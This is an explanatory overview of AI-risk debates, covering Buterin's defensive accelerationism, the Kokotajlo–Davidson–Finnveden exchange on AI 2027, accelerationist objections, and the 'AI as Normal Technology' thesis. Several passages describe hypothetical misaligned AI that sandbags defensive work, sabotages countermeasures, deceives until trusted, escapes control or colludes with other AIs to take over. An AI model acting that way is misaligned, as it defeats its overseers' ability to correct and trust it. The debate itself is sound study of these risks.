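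These defences depend on one another. Local authorities must control physical security, and the hostile AI must not be able to hack every country's defences at once or persuade people that they have nothing to fear. Even then, Buterin doesn't promise that humans would win, and he calls an all-out biological war with an AI extremely dangerous. He hopes that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk losing it on an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

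Most of this depends on the second-best AI staying close to the best. Buterin agrees that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. In 2023 he warned that this could easily happen, because a self-improving AI might pull ahead very quickly. He also doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance, partly because of his experience with Ethereum, whose community had to work hard to reduce the network's dependence on a single program, Prysm, and bring its share down from over 70% to under 45%. By 2025 he treated the gap between AIs as something policy could change, and he wanted to spread AI capabilities more widely and discourage an American race to beat China.

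He still wanted to slow down superintelligence, which he thought would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thought the least intrusive method would probably be a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He called his arguments speculative and said nobody should act as if they were nearly certain. Kokotajlo (2025) shared the essay the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk.

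Buterin hopes that humans will merge with AI in the long term. People would begin with tools that involve them at every step, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns. Later they would connect their brains to computers, and eventually they might upload their minds. He admits that this gets weird, but he prefers it to a world of superintelligences separate from humans because humans would still have some say in what happens.

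### Who does the work, and who pays?

Some defensive accelerationist work predates the term. In 2021, a large accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that CryptoRelief had moved from emergency Covid aid to building up medical research in India, while Balvi funded air monitoring, far-UVC research, cheap tests and vaccines. Balvi requires its projects to be open source so that others can check and copy them.

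The first large d/acc event was a one-day summit in November 2024 at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. According to Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), the day covered subjects from cryptocurrency security to biological defence and neurotechnology, and Buterin closed it with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields took an interest in one another's work, though he was not a neutral observer, since he spoke at the event and originated the idea. Entrepreneur First, a London investor that helps people start companies, has run a programme for founders of defensive technology companies under the related name def/acc. A small d/acc research group hopes to strengthen the philosophy by critically examining its categories.

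All such work is hard to fund. Anyone can copy an open-source vaccine, for example, so it is hard to earn a living from inventing one. Buterin wants donors to fund such projects without letting a committee of insiders choose them. In his scheme, called deep funding, human jurors judge which project in each of a few pairs has contributed more to some result. Competing AI models then estimate the answers for all the other pairs, and the estimates from the models that best match the jurors determine each project's share of the money.

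### Buterin in 2026

Buterin's later statements put more weight on who gets to use AI. In February 2026 he posted an updated view of how Ethereum and AI might work together. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, it put human freedom and empowerment first. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, discusses Buterin's idea of "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

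That October he praised Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, for deliberately leaving advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he thinks restricting what a model can do is much less harmful than restricting who may use it, because restricting access could lead to identity checks, surveillance and several classes of citizen with different access to AI. He also said the world needed as much time as possible to repair old software before the most powerful cyberattacks arrived. iProUP reports that by then he had put $40 million into secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity.

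A month later he sounded less hopeful about getting that time. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that Buterin considers slowing AI down hopeless and fears that safety will be only for a few. "Hopeless" is Dobler's paraphrase, and Buterin may still have wanted a delay but stopped expecting one.

On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* described Buterin's criticism of Plan C, a strategy in which AI companies that care about safety would try to get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He warned that this would concentrate decisions about AI and could make even the safety-minded companies distrust one another. He argued for stronger defences in more places, wider access to models that anyone can download, and splitting up model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), presumably so that nobody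 holds a whole model alone. His own 2025 proposal also included a halt, so the halt itself is probably not his main objection. His version would stop everyone at once, without first putting one group in the lead.

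## What have the two camps said about defensive accelerationism?

Buterin's 2023 essay had an unusually friendly reception. 80,000 Hours claimed in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, that both camps had found the essay "basically reasonable". The post introduced the organisation's 2024 interview with Buterin, in which Wiblin said the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to warnings about AI, had shared with approval. 80,000 Hours had reason to play up the essay's reception when promoting its own episode, and people can share an essay without accepting its conclusions. But Buterin also recalled the responses as mostly positive, with some criticism.

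Nielsen called the essay thoughtful and praised it for managing tensions that other visions of technology leave out. Some people who distrusted the AI safety movement thought d/acc was the most acceptable compromise anyone had offered. They also thought it could split worried technology enthusiasts from people who wanted AI banned.

Buterin thinks the essay appealed to both camps because it took two fears seriously, that AI will kill everyone and that a world government will use AI to rule forever. Wiblin had reached a similar view, suspecting that a disagreement about trust in authority underlies the one about technical risk. He attributed his own trust to growing up in Australia, where institutions were mostly benevolent. Buterin, who was born in Russia, replied that distrust of authority is not peculiar to libertarians. He said people who would accept their own government running the world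 might feel differently if the government were chosen at random.

Some admirers read the essay selectively. Unchained welcomed it as closer to e/acc than to effective altruism and thought Buterin had given "short shrift" to science-fiction fantasies of destructive AI. But he had argued at length that AI could cause extinction, and in 2023 he put the chance of an outcome that bad at about 10%. By the time of the interview he had lowered his estimate to 8 or 9%.

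Wiblin put a cynic's version of this to Buterin, that people loved the essay because it never chose a side. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by telling builders what to build than by pushing for faster or slower progress. That is a fair defence of the essay's subject, but it leaves open whether progress should be faster or slower. A listener who commented on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* found Buterin's logic "very unclear" and wished Wiblin had pressed him harder.

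### Does AI favour the attacker?

Some readers who liked Buterin's values doubted that AI would advance those values. To manipulate someone, an AI needs only a measurable goal, such as getting her to send money, and many attempts to learn from. An AI that protects her has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. People often disagree about the difference, so its trainers have much less to train it on. The manipulative AI could therefore improve faster, even if the two started out equal.

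AI may also favour large organisations. Companies struggle to grow past a certain size partly because their employees misunderstand one another and pursue their own interests. Copies of a single AI could share knowledge and goals, so one company might run far more of the economy than any company can today. Even tools that look decentralised can depend on big producers. Buterin would like every village to have its own solar power, but a village can't make solar panels, so whoever owns the factories keeps some leverage over the village.

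The historical evidence for his view is mixed. The forum post about his interview names the Mohists of ancient China as forerunners of d/acc because they helped cities build better walls. Those walls reduced the harm from invasions until better siege weapons overcame them. A defensive advantage can therefore be temporary, which matters a great deal if the attacker is an AI that keeps improving.

Nielsen was "very skeptical" that many rival AIs could keep one another in check, because information businesses often end up with one dominant winner. Buterin shares much of this doubt. In the interview, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable, but if more capable AIs also improve faster, the gap widens. For example, if growth rates are proportional to capability and start at 20% a year for the leader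 and 10% for the follower, the leader is six times as capable after four years of continuous growth. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, in which whoever makes one decisive discovery quickly finds all the others and takes over.

Nielsen worried mainly about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, we live in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, and Nielsen suspects that our only protection is not to discover them. D/acc has no method for keeping things undiscovered, and one would be hard to design, since someone has to know roughly what a recipe looks like to steer researchers away from it.

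In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues for making the world less vulnerable. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because hunting wolves requires a power that watches everyone. Kokotajlo also prefers to protect potential victims where that works, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody could give everyone adequate body armour. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, and he thinks superintelligence requires the most powerful AIs themselves to be trustworthy.

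### When the first failure is fatal

Buterin is encouraged by a pattern in the history of technology, in which one generation of inventions causes a problem and the next solves it. Critics replied that smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer all did damage for years before anyone fixed them, and that people might not get a second attempt with superintelligence.

Whether there is a second chance depends partly on how much an AI gains from extra computing power. Suppose a newer AI escapes with 100 times as much computing power as an older one its makers still control. If effectiveness rises in proportion to computing power, the escaped AI is 100 times as effective. But if it rises with the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase adds one point, the escaped AI might score 8 and the older one 6. People who still had most of the world's weapons and factories might make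 up that difference, using the older AI to fight the escaped one. Some defenders of Buterin's position expect returns to diminish in roughly this way.

A small difference in score can still lead to a large difference in how often each side wins. A chess player who is only slightly better at each move can win nearly every game. Diminishing returns make a second chance more likely, but they don't guarantee it.

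### Where are the defences we could already have?

Yudkowsky raised a different problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's July 2025 LessWrong post. He had not yet read Buterin's essay, so he repeated a question he had asked more generally on X. If gradual AI progress means that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI, where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? "AI-induced psychosis" refers to delusions that some people seem to develop or deepen in long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences before the next pandemic.

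Buterin agrees with much of this history. In the 2024 interview he complained that Covid vaccine programmes had stalled after their early success, and that hardly anyone installs equipment to clean indoor air, though everyone who thinks about the idea favours it. He said many such measures could be taken without authoritarianism and for "maybe at most $5 billion of government money". He sees this neglect as a reason to campaign for defences, whereas Yudkowsky takes it as evidence that people will neglect them next time too.

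Nielsen attributes the neglect to safety often being a public good. It protects people whether or not they pay for it, so companies supply too little. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. D/acc's advice to engineers is to build profitable things that protect people, but Nielsen says Buterin never specifies how to change markets so that those things become profitable. Buterin's later deep funding scheme is at best a partial answer, because it allocates donors' money but doesn't raise more.

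Time may also be short, an objection Buterin called a "fair critique" in the interview. He replied that he puts some probability on superintelligence arriving in five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred, so it is worth preparing for all three. He added that anyone who wants more time must say what it is for, and his answer is to build the long-term defences. His later proposals for liability and a pause responded more directly to the objection, since they would provide some of that time.

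### If the most powerful AIs build the defences

Kokotajlo's main objection is about who would build the new technology. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes that its AIs share its values. Although the scenario doesn't spell this out, Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies and their AIs buying, joining or crushing their rivals during 2028. Many wonderful inventions follow, as Buterin said they should, but nearly all of them come from AIs pursuing their own goals.

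This would ruin Buterin's plan to give each person a slightly weaker AI loyal to them. Nobody in the scenario knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only serious competitor is a Chinese company, DeepCent, whose AIs are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI adviser anyway, and Kokotajlo thinks they'd be right not to.

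Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection. He thought it was a mistake for Buterin to accept almost the whole scenario and then look for weak points in the attack at the end, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better plan than any human could describe. He also thought the AIs could fail to produce whatever defence would have stopped them, or produce a poor version of it. Another commenter gave the example of an AI designing an air filter that stops every virus except the one the AI intends to release.

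The most detailed defence of Buterin's view came from Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI could improve and who might gain power from it. He argued that an AI that sandbagged, or deliberately held back important work, would risk being caught. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff, who don't want to die, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the humans found an excellent idea that a much more capable AI had missed, that would be evidence of sandbagging, and the company could train the AI to stop. Davidson admitted that a real company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that he wasn't sure how much it would help.

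Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. He thinks that if outside experts listed the ten best ways to stop the company from gathering unaccountable power, they might well find that it was doing none of them. That wouldn't prove bad intent, because reasonable people disagree about priorities. Similarly, an AI could visibly take on generous defensive projects while neglecting only the few that mattered. Some employees would suspect it, but too few to shut it down.

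Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the analogy understated what a united company could do. If all of OpenBrain insisted on better defences, it would be like the American government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI, which would probably have a large effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about China and terrorists, with perhaps a few junior employees who are afraid of it. Davidson's test could therefore work in a company that already suspects its AI, unlike the one in the scenario.

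### How far behind can the defenders be?

Even if a company had a trustworthy AI, Kokotajlo feared that it would lose if it were six months behind the leader. The stronger AI could find an attack that the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

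Davidson thought six months would be fine, because an AI takeover and building large physical defences would both take years. He concluded that if a single careful company could protect the world when the others had failed, governments should be wary of merging all advanced AI work into one project. But his argument depends on slow construction, which also delays the filters and lamps. Slow construction helps the defenders most if the attacker needs more new factories than they do.

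Finnveden worried that several hostile AIs might cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide what was left. Davidson asked why the AIs wouldn't side with humans instead. A single AI that betrayed the others could expose the plot, and people could offer it a reward under laws they intend to keep. The plotters would be breaking the law and lying to take power, which gives them less reason to believe one another's promises. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought such a deal would be worthless because humans couldn't enforce it against something so much more intelligent, and any tool the AI supplied for checking its honesty would have a hidden flaw.

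Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals but didn't expect this to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought an AI with unlimited appetites might demand a large share of all future resources, and that humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of that much. Davidson answered that only a few people would have to make the offer, and that an AI with modest appetites might accept much less. He eventually agreed that superintelligent AIs would become competent dealmakers while humans might well not. After this exchange, Buterin's plan looks possible but depends on several institutions acting more wisely than they usually do.

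### What Kokotajlo conceded

Kokotajlo conceded that longer timelines leave more room for defences, and that Buterin was right to worry about people who see a single dominant AI as the only way forward. He also accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if people need their own tools for protection. He thought a careful rival with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including a biological one. His gut feeling was that a real conflict would be messier than the extermination in *AI 2027*, which he and his co-writers had kept short and simple.

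He still expected humans to lose. He thought meeting Buterin's conditions for a successful defence might prevent a sudden total victory by the AI, but not a defeat in the war that followed. France could protect its electricity grid perfectly and still face armies of robots built by the two largest economies in the world. Finnveden suggested having different companies' AIs run different military units, but he feared all of them might be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo doubted the United States would try this, because it would lose time against China and had already convinced itself that its AIs were safe.

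Kokotajlo preferred international coordination to govern the most advanced AI, and thought it could work even if attack generally beats defence. A political science student who joined the discussion was doubtful, because China, the United States and three other countries can each veto binding United Nations Security Council resolutions. Kokotajlo's alternative therefore has a problem similar to Buterin's, because it needs rival powers to agree before a disaster forces them to.

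He also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a page on the defensive technologies, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027* and up to three pages on what happens until 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective tools, because nobody would have the skill before 2028 and by then the hostile AI would already be undermining them. "I hope I'm wrong," he added. It was a good challenge because d/acc is easiest to believe in as a list of separate inventions, and in a scenario Buterin would have to put them in order and specify who builds each one.

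### The accelerationists' case

Accelerationists have published much less criticism of d/acc by name. Andreessen shared the essay, and Buterin had presented d/acc as a more selective form of e/acc. In the 2024 interview, Buterin also suggested work that would appeal to e/acc's followers, saying that people who dream of humanity becoming superintelligent should build brain-computer interfaces and tools for working alongside AI. Someone who likes technology and growth could accept nearly all of this without feeling criticised.

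Buterin and Verdon debated the two philosophies in March 2026, in a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration or it is beyond human control. The show's summary defines e/acc as the belief that "progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as accelerating carefully to avoid losing control. It lists the topics but not each man's arguments, so Verdon's case against steering is easier to find in e/acc's manifesto.

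The debaters discussed thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for more than twenty minutes before they reached what a16z crypto labels "the core disagreement". Physics is central to e/acc. According to the manifesto, the universe has a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and people should go along with it. If that is right, anyone who tries to hold technology back is working against that bias and will probably lose to others who don't.

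Even if this is true, it concerns the direction of civilisation over very long periods, while Buterin is asking which machines to build this decade. A virus and a vaccine both obey the laws of thermodynamics, as do a surveillance camera and an encrypted telephone. An engineer therefore can't use a bias towards using more energy to decide which to make first, and d/acc is a proposal for people to choose that order.

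Verdon has a more political objection to slowing down. Introducing him in *Accelerate or Die!*, the investor Joe Lonsdale said he had started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements", and Verdon's interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold includes a segment on doomers and the centralisation of power. Neither is a response to d/acc. Eddy Lazzarin, who moderated the 2026 debate, also argues against an AI pause in an episode listed on the page for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a repeat broadcast of the debate.

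Wiblin suggested to Buterin that the two camps disagree only about the order of inventions, since everyone wants all the good ones eventually. Buterin replied that a pause might be dangerous because enforcing it would probably take something like a global government. An AI one step short of a deadly superintelligence could earn trillions of dollars or help a country take over the world, so whoever enforced the pause would need enough power to stop people from pursuing those gains. Factions would then fight to control that power, and they might go on to ban genetic enhancement of human intelligence or anything else they disliked. Wiblin answered that people in both camps would at least see this as an undesirable side effect.

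That argument also counts against the soft pause Buterin later proposed, because institutions able to switch off the world's industrial AI would attract people who wanted to use them for other purposes. An accelerationist who fears permanent controls has reason to object to this part of d/acc, even if he supports defensive technologies such as air filters.

Accelerationists could also object to anyone deciding which technologies count as defensive, because Andreessen distrusts planners and the movement has faith in what a commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". Someone with that faith would expect customers to reward useful protection and would see little need for a movement to select it.

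Buterin would reply that he mostly wants to persuade people. He told Wiblin that ideas can change what people choose to build without first changing any laws. Persuasion avoids the need for a planner, but it doesn't solve the problem of underfunded defences that Nielsen identified. Subsidies or restrictions would better address the doom-leaning camp's objections, but either would require someone to decide what qualifies.

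### Does d/acc exclude anything?

People in both camps can complain that d/acc covers too much. The 2023 essay ranged from vaccines and Community Notes to brain-computer interfaces, and some readers couldn't find a single idea that connected these topics. Nielsen thought it would be "very tricky" even to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Nuclear powers often describe their weapons as purely defensive, and a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, even though a vaccine isn't a weapon.

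Buterin excludes military technology. He warned Wiblin against working on it, even though Ukraine's war at sea might seem like an ideal example of defence: by his account, Ukraine has no real navy yet cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Someone might start because of the war in Ukraine, he argued, and find a year later that the same weapons are being used in Gaza. He doesn't want to rely on one side staying both virtuous and dominant. Many accelerationists who are keen on weapons companies would disagree with him.

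AI that finds security flaws in software is a harder test, because it helps attackers as well as defenders. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software in one day. The software company then needs a week to write a fix, and hospitals take another 90 days to install it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers find the flaw on the first day and have 97 days to use it. If the software company gets the model 100 days early, hospitals will have installed the fix before attackers get the model.

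The differential part of d/acc clearly favours the head start. But someone has to choose who gets it, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. A large company or an intelligence agency would probably be chosen, but the volunteers who maintain a small, widely used program might not be.

When Buterin praised Moonshot AI in 2026 for leaving advanced hacking skills out of an open model, he favored another approach, in which everyone gets the same model but nobody gets the most dangerous ability from it. The drawbacks are that the volunteers lose a tool for repairing their code and a government can still build its own. The restriction also may not last. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that people already modify open models to remove their safeguards. Leaving a skill out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, but someone with enough data and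 computing power could still teach the model that skill. Buterin and Kokotajlo's shared sympathy for open source therefore makes most sense if open models help defenders more than attackers.

D/acc therefore gives a clear reason not to release the full model to everyone on the first day. It doesn't settle whether to give trusted defenders a head start or to leave the skill out for everyone, and two people who accept Buterin's principles could disagree about that.

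## What does the normal technology thesis claim?

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, which they say was a coincidence. They begin by explaining that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present AI is a tool and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is inaccurate. The prediction is that AI will still be a tool for the foreseeable future, and that it will transform the economy over decades. The prescription is that people should stay in control of AI, and can do so without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

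The prediction depends partly on people following the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust to it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. That is a sensible view of history, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If a reckless company let an AI run a power grid and caused a disaster, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the company had ignored their advice.

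### From invention to diffusion

The essay divides technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws or new kinds of firms. Narayanan gave examples of each stage in his slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference.

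| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| **Innovation** | An AI code editor | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product | Reliability lags behind capability |
| **Adoption** | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
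| **Diffusion** | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Faster progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next. Suppose a town takes 90 days to approve a new house. Its staff spend 10 days checking the plans, and the other 80 days go to notifying neighbours, holding a hearing and inspecting the site. An AI that checks the plans in one day would cut the total to 81 days. A far better AI that checks them in a minute would save only one more day. To approve houses much faster, the town would have to change its rules.

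"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factory owners gained little from electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

Turning a method into a product can also be slow. AI researchers often cite the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for methods but not for products. The systems that choose what people see on social media use general machine learning, but engineers still have to write the business rules, the interface and other code, which can total around a million lines. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has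 written down, so developers may have to learn how each industry, or even each firm, works.

"AI as Normal Technology" cautions against using exam scores to forecast AI's effect on professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Preparing a legal filing is much harder to score because it takes judgement, and good lawyers can disagree about the right strategy. The paper argues that, in general, the tasks that are easiest to test are the least like professional work.

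### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do the most harm. In earlier research they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions about their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that might arise. Another reason may be that complex models often predict people's behaviour little better than simple ones, so an agency may have nothing to gain by switching.

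"AI as Normal Technology" gives a tool from Epic, which makes software for hospital records, as an example of a failure. The tool was supposed to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mind Matters (2021) reports an independent test on 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The tool raised an alert for only 843 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, so it missed two-thirds. It also raised alerts for 6,128 patients who didn't have sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false.

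Epic trained its sepsis warning model on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made the model look accurate in the company's own tests, but a warning is of little use once the doctor has started treatment. The case is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but it is weaker evidence that they do, because hospitals were already using Epic's tool before anyone outside the company had credibly tested it.

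Self-driving cars fit the thesis better than AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which engineers used to improve the car again. But this took more than two decades. Companies could expand their road tests only gradually because a car that is still learning can kill someone.

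Governments can also impose limits. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices probably caused in part by automated trading, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. "AI as Normal Technology" calls for similar rules wherever AI takes on dangerous work.

### Counting users and counting hours

A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 12 to 84 minutes per worker, or half an hour to three and a half hours per user if 40% of workers were users.

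The study's estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of work hours spent using AI gives 25% at both ends of the range, so the estimate amounts to assuming that AI made each hour of use about a quarter more productive. A tool can therefore help its users a lot and still barely affect the economy if they use it for only a small share of their work hours. If people used AI for 30% of their work hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 7.5%.

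The study also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in three years. "AI as Normal Technology" objects that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used either one. Measured by hours of use, it suggests, AI may have spread much more slowly.

The 2025 guide separates deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people take much longer to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are keen users of AI, called this "pretty depressing".

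### Capability, power and two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" muddles the debate because it covers two different things. They split it into capability, which is how well a system does a task, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A chess program is more capable than any human player but has no power beyond the board. A clerk with no special talent can have a lot of power if the job includes control over a town's water supply. An AI's owners can still decide which bank accounts and machines it may use, however capable it becomes.

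Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the doom-leaning camp mainly about control. That camp expects a sufficiently capable system to get power that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control through audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. They wrote in 2025 that keeping control this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

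"AI as Normal Technology" also expresses doubt that AI can surpass humans at most tasks by as wide a margin as it has in chess, where more computing power lets a machine look further ahead. Medical researchers are held back by missing knowledge, and they have to run trials to get it. Writing also has limits that faster calculation doesn't overcome. The paper argues that human ability isn't fixed by biology either, since people get better at many tasks by using tools, including AI.

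They make two predictions that others can test:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They mean this particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.
- The same is true of persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

The forecasting prediction is based on the idea that some events are unpredictable for anyone. Suppose the best possible forecaster, given all the available information, could call 70% of close elections correctly, and a good human team already calls 68%. Then no AI could beat the team by more than two percentage points. Better polls would raise the 70% limit, but they would also help the human team.

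An AI that forecasts better than an untrained person would not refute the first prediction, and one that persuades people to give to a charity they are glad to support would not refute the second. "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't specify how large a lead would be meaningful, so a narrow result would be open to dispute.

If people keep the power, much of their work will be directing and supervising AI systems. Narayanan compares this to the industrial revolution, which also redefined most work. He is wary of predictions that a whole occupation will vanish. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was time to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but official projections still show the profession growing. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the growth to any particular skill at which radiologists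 beat AI.

### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

"AI as Normal Technology" discusses accidents together with arms races, in which companies or countries deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight because their rivals are doing so. The paper predicts that the danger will vary by industry. A car crash is public and easy to trace, so it can badly hurt a careless company's business. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis. Where harm is harder to trace, markets give companies less reason to be careful, and regulators have more to do.

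Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect such races between countries, because a country with lax rules would suffer most of the accidents itself. This argument doesn't cover military AI, which they agree is a concern but leave out of the essay, or cyberattacks on other countries, which they treat as misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers can prevent misuse by building a harmless model. A chatbot asked to help write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things" in *At a glance*, an index of their essays. They would put most of the defences outside the model, for example in filters that catch fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

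In a thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. *AI as Normal Technology* replies that nobody would give a system that much power before it had done many smaller jobs, and that an AI this literal-minded would have failed at those. A harder case is an AI that understands what its makers want but behaves well only until they trust it. The essay treats such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for both during testing and once the system is in use. Kokotajlo and his colleagues dispute this view, along with much else in the thesis, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

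Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research or observation could settle the question, not simply that the risk is unlikely. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements of the asteroid's course, and better measurements soon ruled out a collision. A 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war is different, because everyone knows a nuclear war is possible, and more measurement wouldn't reveal whether one will happen.

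"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should respond to a speculative risk mainly by funding research, not by adopting costly policies that assume the danger is real. But unlike astronomers, who can watch an asteroid from a safe distance, researchers may have to build very capable AI to find out whether it is dangerous, and by then it could be too late.

### Resilience before restriction

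Many proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would limit who may build or own powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, a term also used for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think these limits would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. They also think the limits would make any failure more sudden, because a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be unprepared when the technology spread anyway.

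Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their essay, this includes protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Narayanan also wants governments to help useful AI spread by paying for training, open data and energy supplies.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) developed this policy further in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Two weeks earlier, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had accepted the thesis's account of slow economic change but argued that AI's risks were abnormal, because new dangers can surprise even the developers. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation. The reply explained that the thesis's views on jobs and on misuse rest on different arguments.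 Slow diffusion delays the effects on employment, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. The danger from misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

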